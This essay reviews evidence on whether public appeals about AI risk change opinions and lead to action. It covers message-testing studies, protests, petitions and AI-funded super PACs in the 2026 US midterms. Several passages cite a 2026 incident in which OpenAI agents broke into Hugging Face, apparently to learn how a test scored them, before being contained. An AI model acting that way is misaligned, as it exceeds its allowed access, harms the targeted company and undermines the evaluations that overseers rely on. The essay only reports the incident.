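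In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues say that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense. They want people to put more effort into getting laws passed after an accident. They also doubt that unrest over automation would lead to a ban. Such unrest, including that of the English Luddites, has usually delayed machines without getting them banned, and the main exception they offer is New Jersey's rule against drivers pumping their own petrol. They argue that unemployed Americans would have little influence on China, and that fast automation could make a ban harder because an economy that relies on AI will struggle to give it up.

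Forecasts of job losses may also move the public less than actual losses would. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* describes a study in which warnings that AI could soon automate many jobs left most Americans' views on government policy unchanged.

The best defence of public appeals is that people still have to decide what an accident means. The Hugging Face break-in can be seen as a careless test or as a sign that companies cannot control their systems, and campaigners can argue for the second interpretation. The accident was only the middle part of the argument in the message that Engagious found to work with both conservatives and liberals, and someone had to supply the rest.

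Coxon's resignation is harder to interpret. Fortune counts it as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety from frontier companies since 2023, and news of it spread much further than news of the earlier ones. It came two months after the break-in, so the public may have been more ready to listen. But senior colleagues also backed him openly, and that alone might explain the wider attention.

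### What the objections predict

The manipulation charge implies that appeals are powerful, while Olson's argument and the argument from accidents imply that they are weak. The same appeal cannot be both, and each argument's predictions can be tested against evidence.

If campaigners are manipulating people, concern should fall when people hear the other side or learn how a group chose its message, and groups should change their themes when the polls change, even if nothing about AI has. Concern that survived a good rebuttal would be evidence against manipulation. No study of messages can show whether AI is dangerous.

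If calls for a pause backfire politically, we would expect moderate legislators to back away from milder safety bills after a pause bill appears, and the parties to move further apart. If moderates instead take up softer versions of the same demand, that would support the commenters who wanted a radical flank.

If Olson's argument is right, people will act mainly where the stakes are personal or local, as when a company plans a data centre next door, and few will campaign for limits on frontier training, even among those who fear extinction. Industry would then have the most success in committees and technical rule-making, where few voters are watching. If large numbers of people campaigned for a treaty without any personal reward, that would be evidence against the argument. Applied to countries, the argument predicts that after one country restrains its developers, training will grow elsewhere.

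If only accidents matter, public opinion and law should change after accidents and stay the same between them, however hard anyone campaigns. The most useful test would compare places that experienced the same accident, some with an organised campaign and some without. If only the places with a campaign passed a law, the accident was not enough by itself.

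## Experiments on whether appeals change opinions about AI

Several of these disputes depend on whether hearing an appeal changes what people think. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to receive either the message or, as a control group, nothing or an unrelated text. The two groups will be alike on average, so if their later answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. Some of the most cited studies of AI messages have no control group. They can show campaigners which messages people prefer, but not whether any message changed anyone's opinion.

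### Ranking messages against each other

The advice to talk about jobs and children is based on a study of this kind. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

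Suppose Maria sees messages about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Her two picks show how she ranks five of the six possible pairs, all except children and inequality. The method also stops her from calling everything very important, as people tend to do on rating scales.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose 100 people saw Maria's four messages and answered like this (the numbers are invented):

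| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Inequality | 12 | 30 | −0.18 |
| Extinction | 8 | 50 | −0.42 |

The scores always add up to zero because every question produces one "most" and one "least", so some messages must score below zero however good they all are. If researchers showed each message to a separate group, and the four messages raised the share of people willing to sign a petition by 12, 11, 10 and 9 percentage points, all four would be excellent, but extinction would still come last. The table could look the same if the true effects were 2, 1, 0 and −1 points, so researchers would need a control group to tell the two cases apart.

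In the real test, jobs scored highest and children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly, mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the theme itself appeals to people. By contrast, one mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. The extinction result should therefore be treated with caution too, since three sentences are a small sample of the ways to warn people about extinction.

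Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people act, but they asked which were compelling, and people do not always judge correctly what would make them act. The researchers also work for organisations that already favoured talking about everyday harms, though their method means they could do little to bias the results except through the wording of the messages.

The test also treats children and extinction as alternative themes, although one warning can use both. The ranking doesn't show how well a combined warning would work.

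### British studies that disagree about the order

Other studies produce different rankings, partly because their questions cover different things. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) describes a survey of 2,004 British adults early that year. Teneo, which advises companies on their communications, asked people to choose the most important drawback of AI from a list of six. The most common choice, at 24%, was that AI is developing faster than the rules meant to control it and may do large-scale or irreversible harm in unpredictable ways. Fraud and abuse came next at 22%, followed by the loss of middle-income jobs at 15%. AI's use of electricity and other resources came last, at 6%.

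Teneo also asked 102 MPs which argument against AI would most persuade their colleagues. Fraud and abuse got 31%, unpredictable harm 29%, and jobs 17%. These are MPs' guesses about other MPs, but they suggest that MPs would listen to a warning about losing control of AI.

Another British study from the same months found that people were most willing to act after reading about AI's environmental harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026, run by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. The trial was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships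 38 and human extinction 14.

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index to the highest result. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act, and the actual difference in willingness to act between extinction and the top scorer could be large or small. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, so they were not generally apathetic.

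This is very probably the unnamed British study that Ng cites in *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, since his letter appeared at about the right time and the main results agree. However, Ng lists harm to children among the messages that motivate people, whereas the founder who described the trial says it did not cover children and AI companions. In describing its plans on Manifund, the lab acknowledges that a message that works in a controlled setting may not move people in the real world.

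Something close to loss of control came first and the environment last in Teneo's British survey, while the environment came first and extinction last in the other. These results are compatible if people judge how bad a problem is separately from whether they would act on it. Someone may think runaway AI is the worse danger but be more willing to act against a data centre, because a council can refuse one. The wording may also matter. It is much easier to believe that AI could cause "large-scale or irreversible harm" than that it could kill everyone, and Teneo's respondents could choose the first without believing the second.

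The choice of themes also limits what each study can show. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment among their six themes, so they could not have found that it beat jobs.

The founder reports that anger was the only emotion in the trial that predicted action. Unless the lab also varied how angry people were, this is a correlation, and people who were already inclined to campaign may have been angrier.

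### What headlines about catastrophe do to beliefs

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report the largest experiments with a control group, three preregistered studies from 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, but people who sign up for Prolific are not a random sample of the public.

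Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. That is a modest but respectable effect for five headlines. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. They had registered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would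 pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The "capability" measure is ambiguous. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would cause the harm or be capable of causing it, and someone could believe that AI is capable of killing everyone without expecting it to happen. They noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. But the effect on beliefs about catastrophe that they describe in the text is for the capability measure.

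The experiments mainly tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the first, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too, by 0.18 on a five-point scale. The third found a smaller rise that was not statistically significant after correction. The second experiment asked a different question, and people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

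*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", but the results are a little weaker than that. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, though one of their three experiments showed a hint of it.

People also thought AI was less capable of causing catastrophe than immediate harms, and less likely to. But when they rated how significant each outcome would be if it happened, they gave the two about the same score, which is strange when one is the end of humanity and the other is biased software. ControlAI's case for demanding a ban assumes that people respond in proportion to the size of the harm, and this result suggests that many do not. The evidence is limited, though, because people couldn't show on a scale that stops at 10 that they considered one outcome a million times worse than another.

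These experiments test belief, which is only one of the steps between an appeal and a policy. The headlines did not ask anyone to protect a child or write to a legislator, so they were not really appeals. The experiments also predate the break-in at Hugging Face, and people may now interpret a headline about AI escaping human control differently.

### A warning from executives, and a real incident

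The break-in gave message testers an unplanned comparison. Engagious, an American research firm, held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and again on 13 and 20 August. Participants used a dial to record their reactions as they heard a message, so the researchers could see which sentences won or lost support.

The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August, Engagious had replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified by it. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer saw talk of catastrophe as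 scaremongering.

The successful script began with present problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described the break-in, moved to future catastrophes, and finished with specific laws. Engagious had expected to need every part except the break-in. It had not foreseen that people would need a real example before they could believe in the larger danger.

That fits the view that people weigh consequences, because the participants responded to new evidence about what AI can do. The conservatives' rejection of the executives also fits the view that people take cues from those they trust. Other messengers might still persuade conservatives, since Musk, Altman and Amodei all sell AI, and a listener might reasonably wonder why they keep building something they call so dangerous.

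The size of the effect deserves little weight because Engagious reports no scores, does not say how many people took part, and had no control group. Its summary also doesn't name a sponsor, which matters because the research was meant to find a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". Between the two rounds, Engagious added the break-in, replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The groups were also small and may have differed from the start.

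In August participants also mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious thinks its script may have prompted them by mentioning Hollywood. The comparison does not seem to have made them dismiss the danger, which Trippenbach and colleagues had feared it would. Once people have heard about a real break-in, a film may help them imagine what could come next.

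The August sessions took place before METR published its judgment that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test scored them. A listener who learned this later might calm down, because it makes the event less sinister, though some people may find it more worrying that the agents broke into a company for such a trivial reason. A campaign that leaves out METR's judgment risks losing listeners when they hear it from someone else.

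Scientists might be better messengers than executives, although the available test used a message in favor of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed increased their support for beneficial uses of AI. Such messages are meant to lead people to believe the experts and then adjust their views on what should be done. Campaigners against superintelligence can't easily use this method, because experts disagree about the danger and claiming a consensus would mislead people.

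### Stories about one victim

Some older evidence also favours concrete messages. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about a risk from AI, such as a biased facial recognition system, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Every story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that described the scale of the problem with statistics.

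Participants became more concerned after reading either version, but concern rose significantly more among those who read about a single victim. This difference is stronger evidence than the overall increase. People who answer the same question before and after an alarming story may guess what the researchers hope to see, but that should affect both groups about equally.

Garcia's testimony about her son is a message of this kind. An extinction warning usually is not, because it describes everyone dying without focusing on any particular person. But the chemical weapons story shows that a writer can convey a very large danger through one person's story. *The Day After* similarly depicted nuclear war by following a few families in Kansas and Missouri.

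### How listeners react, and what they think afterwards

The most detailed record of reactions to messages about AI is *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), for which YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults in November and December 2025. Respondents listened to five recorded messages in random order. During each message, they moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found it. The slider started at 50, and they had to move it at least once every two seconds. After each message, they gave a considered rating.

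Four messages argued for stronger protection from AI, and one for light rules that encourage innovation. The message closest to an extinction warning, though much milder, was about preventing runaway risks and keeping AI under human control. It did worst while people were listening, starting lowest, at 53.9 after ten seconds, and ending lowest, at 66.1. When the recording stopped, the average briefly fell to 49.7, just below neutral.

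The warning recovered in the considered ratings, and the message about innovation came last instead. The innovation message had started with the highest rating, 62.5, but some groups of listeners liked it less once they had thought about it. A campaigner who looked only at the slider ratings would have dropped the wrong message. The warning's gain in support on reflection is also some evidence against the theory that people push thoughts of disaster out of their minds, although a few minutes is a short time for people to start avoiding a subject.

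The two most successful messages were about copyright and regulation. The copyright message averaged 75.4 in the considered ratings. Its approval rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds as it reached the words "that's not progress; it's robbery", the steepest climb in the test. That line is plainly a moral appeal, and it worked on people with very different views about business. The regulation message averaged 72.7 and proposed an independent regulator that could test, audit and switch off unsafe AI systems. As people heard those powers described, approval rose by 11 to 18 points in every group, and the differences between the groups shrank.

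The second result is more important for frontier AI. A power to switch off unsafe systems would apply to dangerous models as well as harmful products, and people liked it without having to believe that AI would cause human extinction.

Stone concludes that messages succeed when they name who is responsible, describe a specific harm and offer a clear remedy. Five messages are too few to establish this, though the advice is sensible. The messages also differed in subject, so the copyright message may have done well because people care about theft, rather than because of its structure. The warning about runaway AI may have done badly because its remedy, "build safeguards now", was vague. To test whether a clear remedy helps, an experiment would have to keep the subject the same and vary only the remedy.

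These are all ratings of persuasiveness, and people can find a message persuasive because they already agree with it. The test had no control group, so it does not show that anyone's view of AI changed. People also rated every message generously, with even the least popular one scoring well above the midpoint in the considered ratings.

Stone says that philanthropy paid for the study and that no funder influenced it. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* names the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation with an interest in the subject, as its partner in the survey.

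Five focus groups held in April 2026 help explain why the warning did poorly. One woman called it "scaremongering" and compared it with the fuss before the year 2000. Another said that if AI misbehaved, "you can just turn it off". Both objections were easier to make before July, when the break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a real case to cite. But OpenAI eventually contained its agents, so a sceptic could still say that someone turned them off.

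### Raised concern and unchanged policy views

People who become more worried about AI do not always want stronger laws. In a study of warnings about job losses, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people different dates for the arrival of transformative AI, ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), those who read an early date worried slightly more about their jobs, but their views on government support for workers did not change significantly.

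A small change in worry may not be enough to alter someone's views on policy, and people may have settled opinions about welfare that have little to do with AI. The experiment also tested support for safety nets, not for restrictions on AI companies. A person could respond to the threat by wanting those restrictions without wanting safety nets.

People can also support a policy without sharing the fear behind it. In Engagious's July groups, participants supported six safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals in the August script included government safety testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. Conservatives accepted specific measures like these more readily than "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States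 did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to convince people of the risk of extinction to win support for some rules on frontier AI. But people may accept a measure in a focus group without being willing to fight for it, and none of these measures would stop a company from training a more capable model. A ban on superintelligence is a much bigger demand, and its supporters may first have to convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe.

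Other studies measure how people understand AI. In one test described in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. The best explanations taught participants that AI finds patterns in data, and made them less likely to think of it as conscious. A campaigner might welcome that, because the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe does not require a conscious machine. But it could also make the danger seem less plausible, if people conclude that something that finds patterns can't do them much harm. The study did not measure whether people feared AI more or less afterwards.

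### When the other side answers

Most people who hear a warning about AI will also hear that AI will cure diseases or improve public services. Teneo tested such arguments in a randomized experiment, and only one measurably changed opinion. People who read that AI could shorten waiting times and improve care in the National Health Service (NHS) were more likely to support AI, at 56% compared with 45%. Grander promises, such as that AI would make Britain a global success story, had no measurable effect.

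An 11-point effect is large for a single argument and may well be an overestimate. Teneo had to divide its 2,004 participants among several arguments, so each group was fairly small, and the largest of several noisy results tends to be partly due to chance. Teneo also sells advice on persuasion, so it benefits from finding that the right argument can win over the public. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that concern about AI is firmly settled. It also resembles the results for warnings. People responded to an argument about shorter waits for a doctor but not to one about national transformation, much as they responded to an actual break-in but not to an executive's prediction.

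Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development in the American focus groups, and it fared much worse. Participants did not believe its claims about long lives, abundant food and a booming economy, and they rejected the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. But Engagious was working on the case for safety, and may not have written the best version of its opponents' argument. A script about hospital waiting times might have done better.

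Researchers could use such replies to test the critics' charge of manipulation. An experiment could show some people a warning about the Hugging Face incident, others the NHS argument, others both, and a control group neither. Another group could read the warning and then learn that a campaign had chosen it because it tested well. The studies described so far measure each message largely in isolation, so they can't establish whether the charge is true.

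### How long the effects last

Very little is known about whether the effects of messages about AI last. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up. The considered ratings in Stone's survey came soon after each recording. That delay is long enough for a catchy phrase to lose some of its appeal, but it doesn't test whether people remember the message.

Experiments on other political subjects differ on how long persuasion lasts. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when and where a real campaign for governor of Texas ran its advertisements. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found that the views of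 people who read an opinion article still differed from the control group's a month later, though by less than at first.

The difference may be that an article gives readers reasons they can remember, while an advertisement mostly leaves an impression. If so, an hour-long interview about superintelligence could have a more lasting effect than a slogan, but it would reach fewer people who were not already interested.

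How quickly an appeal's effect fades matters because laws take a long time to pass. Suppose an appeal raises concern by eight points and the effect halves each week. After four weeks only half a point is left, and a vote in the legislature may be six months away. A campaign would then have to repeat its message constantly or get people to act immediately, such as by joining a group that will contact them again. News coverage can provide some of the repetition, as it did in the summer and autumn of 2026, but campaigners do not control it.

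Fading effects could also explain why Pew Research Center found almost the same level of general concern in 2026 as in 2023, even though individual messages can raise concern in an experiment. Alternatively, warnings and promises may have cancelled each other out, or most people who could be persuaded may have changed their minds in the first year after ChatGPT's release. An experiment that surveyed the same people again after a week, a month and half a year would help distinguish these explanations, and it would cost far less than most of the campaigns that depend on the answer.

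## From concern to action: petitions, protests and votes

A change of opinion puts little pressure on lawmakers until people act on it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political arguments about AI make people more willing to sign a petition. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most respondents read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictional politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote the technology. A balanced statement combined the two, and a control group read no statement.

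Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition on Change.org. The table shows the control group's answers and the difference each statement made, in percentage points.

| Group | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic statement | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |
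| Balanced statement | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic statement | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The warning about jobs made more people want politicians to act, but it did not measurably make them more willing to act themselves. The true effect on willingness to sign a petition could be anything from a fall of about two points to a rise of about three.

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits the results for the optimistic and balanced statements but not for the pessimistic one, which is the closest to what campaigners say. The falls in support after the other two statements are also less worrying for campaigners than they sound. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, as one would expect after people read that AI will create jobs. The balanced statement mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition, which favoured AI.

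People over 65 were an exception. After reading the pessimistic statement, they were 6.7 points more willing to sign a petition, and their support for the pessimistic petition rose by 7.7 points. The researchers compared many subgroups, so this could be a fluke, but it is worth retesting because older people vote reliably.

The statements were about jobs and the economy, so the experiment can't show whether a warning about extinction would do better or worse. Jobs may be an unusually hard issue to mobilise people around, since many see retraining as their own responsibility. The speaker was also a politician, and a union official or a scientist might have done better.

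### From 1,000 people to 30 signatures

Respondents could follow a link at the end of the survey and actually sign the petition they had chosen. Almost 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign one, and about 3% did. For every 1,000 people, the numbers fell like this:

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | 660 |
| Said they would sign a petition | 430 |
| Signed one | 30 |
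| Signed the pessimistic one | 11 |

About 14 times as many people promised to sign as actually signed. About half of the actual signatures went to the balanced petition, and only 10–13% went to the optimistic one.

The procedure probably explains some of the drop. Battiston and colleagues had wanted to show the link as soon as people chose a petition, but the polling company did not allow it. Respondents saw the link only after finishing a paid task, and to sign they had to go to another website, where their names might be visible. The researchers also could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic statement produced more real signatures.

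More than a quarter of participants in Social Change Lab's British trial actually signed a petition, which is a reason not to treat 3% as a fixed limit. The two studies differed in country, date, petition and procedure, so the gap doesn't prove that the British are more willing to sign or that concern has grown since 2024.

Battiston and colleagues calculate that if 3% of the American public signed a petition, it would have 6.8 million signatures. That is about 50 times the highest count for the Statement on Superintelligence, which people anywhere in the world could sign. The main difference is probably that the survey showed every respondent a petition and asked them to decide whether to sign.

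The experiment also tested how long a message's effects last. In December 2024 and January 2025 the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again and found no remaining difference in policy views between those who had read different statements. With roughly 750 people in each group, the follow-up was too small to detect a surviving effect of two or three points. Donald Trump's election win and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may also have affected people's views. Still, the most natural reading is that the effect of one short statement from a politician wears off within about two months.

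Half of those who answered the follow-up said they had become politically active on AI or would. Most meant talking to family, friends and colleagues. Such conversations are easy to claim in a survey, and a legislator would never hear of them, but they may matter more than they seem, because people often join a campaign when someone they know asks them to.

### Marches in London and San Francisco

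Protests against frontier AI have made demands about development itself, but they have drawn few people. Yeni Safak reported that more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026 to demand that company heads publicly support a pause. PauseAI's British branch held another London march in November, and the outlet gives its attendance only as "hundreds."

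In San Francisco the main organiser was Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who leads Stop the AI Race. The group originally demanded only that the head of every major AI company commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. Financial Express (2026) put its July march at about 400 people, including students and people who work in AI. The only figure for a March demonstration is Trazzi's own, "nearly 200." By November the group wanted a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence. About 150 people came to that month's protest, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report on the Greek site Enikos.

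Smaller gatherings took place in between. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters at a technology conference in September. In October, a new organisation called Irreplaceable held a walkout in 50 American cities and campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) also reported about two dozen people in the San Francisco crowd.

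| Date in 2026 | Place | Demand | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | Company heads support a pause | More than 300 | Yeni Safak |
| March | San Francisco | Each company pauses if the others do | Nearly 200 | The organiser |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Each company pauses if the others do | About 400 | Financial Express |
| 17 September | San Francisco | An end to the AI race | About two dozen | Torrez |
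| 20 October | San Francisco, one of 50 sites | A freeze while Congress writes rules | About two dozen | KQED |
| 14 November | San Francisco | A US–China treaty against superintelligence | About 150 | AFP |
| November | London | A pause and tighter regulation | "Hundreds" | Yeni Safak |

The July march took place on the day OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, five days before anyone outside the companies heard about the break-in. Later crowds in San Francisco were smaller, which suggests the incident did not bring more people onto the streets there. The London figure for November is too vague to compare with February's.

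The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two smallest gatherings were on weekdays and the October and November protests took place in many locations. Stop the AI Race had announced rallies in about 20 cities for November, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. If each had drawn 30 people, the total would have been about 600, more than marched in July. But nobody has published a total, and no single crowd on record since the break-in was clearly larger than July's.

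The people who acted after the break-in were mostly insiders, such as the AI company employees who signed the letter on pacing development and the legislators who proposed banning superintelligence. An accident may therefore influence policy without first drawing a crowd. Africanews' *US* (2026) describes another November rally, outside Anthropic after the company went public, where protesters held signs calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade their own intelligence. That demand is unusually precise, but the outlet did not estimate the turnout.

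The marchers also came for varied reasons. In July they mentioned rising rents, job cuts and environmental harm as well as existential risk. At Irreplaceable's rally in October, the signs included "Water For People, Not Data Centers," although the demand was a freeze on AI development. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this kind of coalition, in which people with everyday grievances support a demand that covers frontier AI. In San Francisco, at least, it hasn't yet drawn more people than the extinction warning did.

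A few people had already gone further than marching. In 2025 Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London to demand a freeze on AI development. Another activist, Guido Reichstadter, fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. A hunger strike is good evidence that someone believes his own warning, which matters when critics call such warnings advertising or manipulation. Few others will copy it. The fast made Trazzi better known, and within a year he was leading marches of several hundred people, though nobody has shown that they came because of it.

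Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the November rally, accepted that the movement might sound like a whisper so far, but she thought enough people whispering together would make a lot of noise.

### What voters told pollsters

Far more people acted on AI in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, although their votes mostly concerned data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

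Some accounts described these figures too broadly. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives the combined 56% as the share influenced by "AI and data centers," which is broader than the answer Nazzaro and Frazin describe. The poll also prompted voters by naming the issue, and the economy, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher.

Concern about AI seems to explain only part of the opposition to data centres. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, published by Talking Points Memo, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed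 distrust of AI or its industry, including one respondent who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment, which is close to what safety campaigners want.

Opponents of data centres were also more likely to plan to vote Democratic, by 48% to 25% in House races, and the link held after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But voting plans may also partly shape views on data centres. Someone who had decided to vote Democratic because of the cost of living could then have adopted the party's view of data centres, as the cue-taking account predicts. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but mostly voted Republican anyway.

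### Industry money and safety money

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic and people connected with the company.

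NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First says it spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. By these figures, the side that wanted more regulation spent more, which is not what we would expect from the free-rider argument. But its money came largely from an AI company and wealthy individuals, so the spending is weak evidence that ordinary citizens had overcome their reasons not to take part.

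The two networks' win rates are hard to compare because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. It backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit's story appeared, with two races undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom ten won.

The industry did badly in close races, but some headlines overstate how badly. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the vote. Cryptocurrency and AI committees backed the losing side in nine of them, spending $74.7 million on those losses. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on the Ohio Senate race, and AI committees lost much smaller sums.

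### The races where AI was an issue

The most expensive fight over AI policy was a Democratic primary in June for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters didn't choose between more regulation and less.

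The attack on Bores may even have hurt the industry. NDTV Profit reports that it mobilised safety advocates, and that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million this year after OpenAI employees objected. A legislator considering a frontier AI law could still conclude from the episode that sponsoring one draws well-funded opposition.

| Race | How AI came up | Result |
|---|---|---|
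| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Bores had co-written the state's frontier AI law | Lost to Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
| Colorado 8th district | Manny Rutinel campaigned on his record on state AI laws | Beat the Republican incumbent |
| South Carolina Senate | Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" | Beat Senator Darline Graham |
| Ohio Senate | Sherrod Brown campaigned on unease about data centres | Beat the Republican incumbent |
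| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa promised to halt data-centre construction | Beat Governor Greg Abbott |

These results come mainly from Stan, from Nazzaro and Frazin, and from Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. They make AI look like a powerful issue. The South Carolina result is especially striking because Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there to support Graham. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, the California bill that Soares had wanted to be blunter, also won a House seat with Public First's help.

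But Democrats did well nearly everywhere. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats at midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Andrews, Brown and Hinojosa might all have won even if nobody had raised the issue of data centres.

Party seems to have mattered much more than AI policy in these races. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. If candidates' positions on AI had decided the races, the Republicans Public First supported should have avoided some of these losses. This comparison is rough because super PAC money is not the same as a visible position, and many voters may not have known where these candidates stood.

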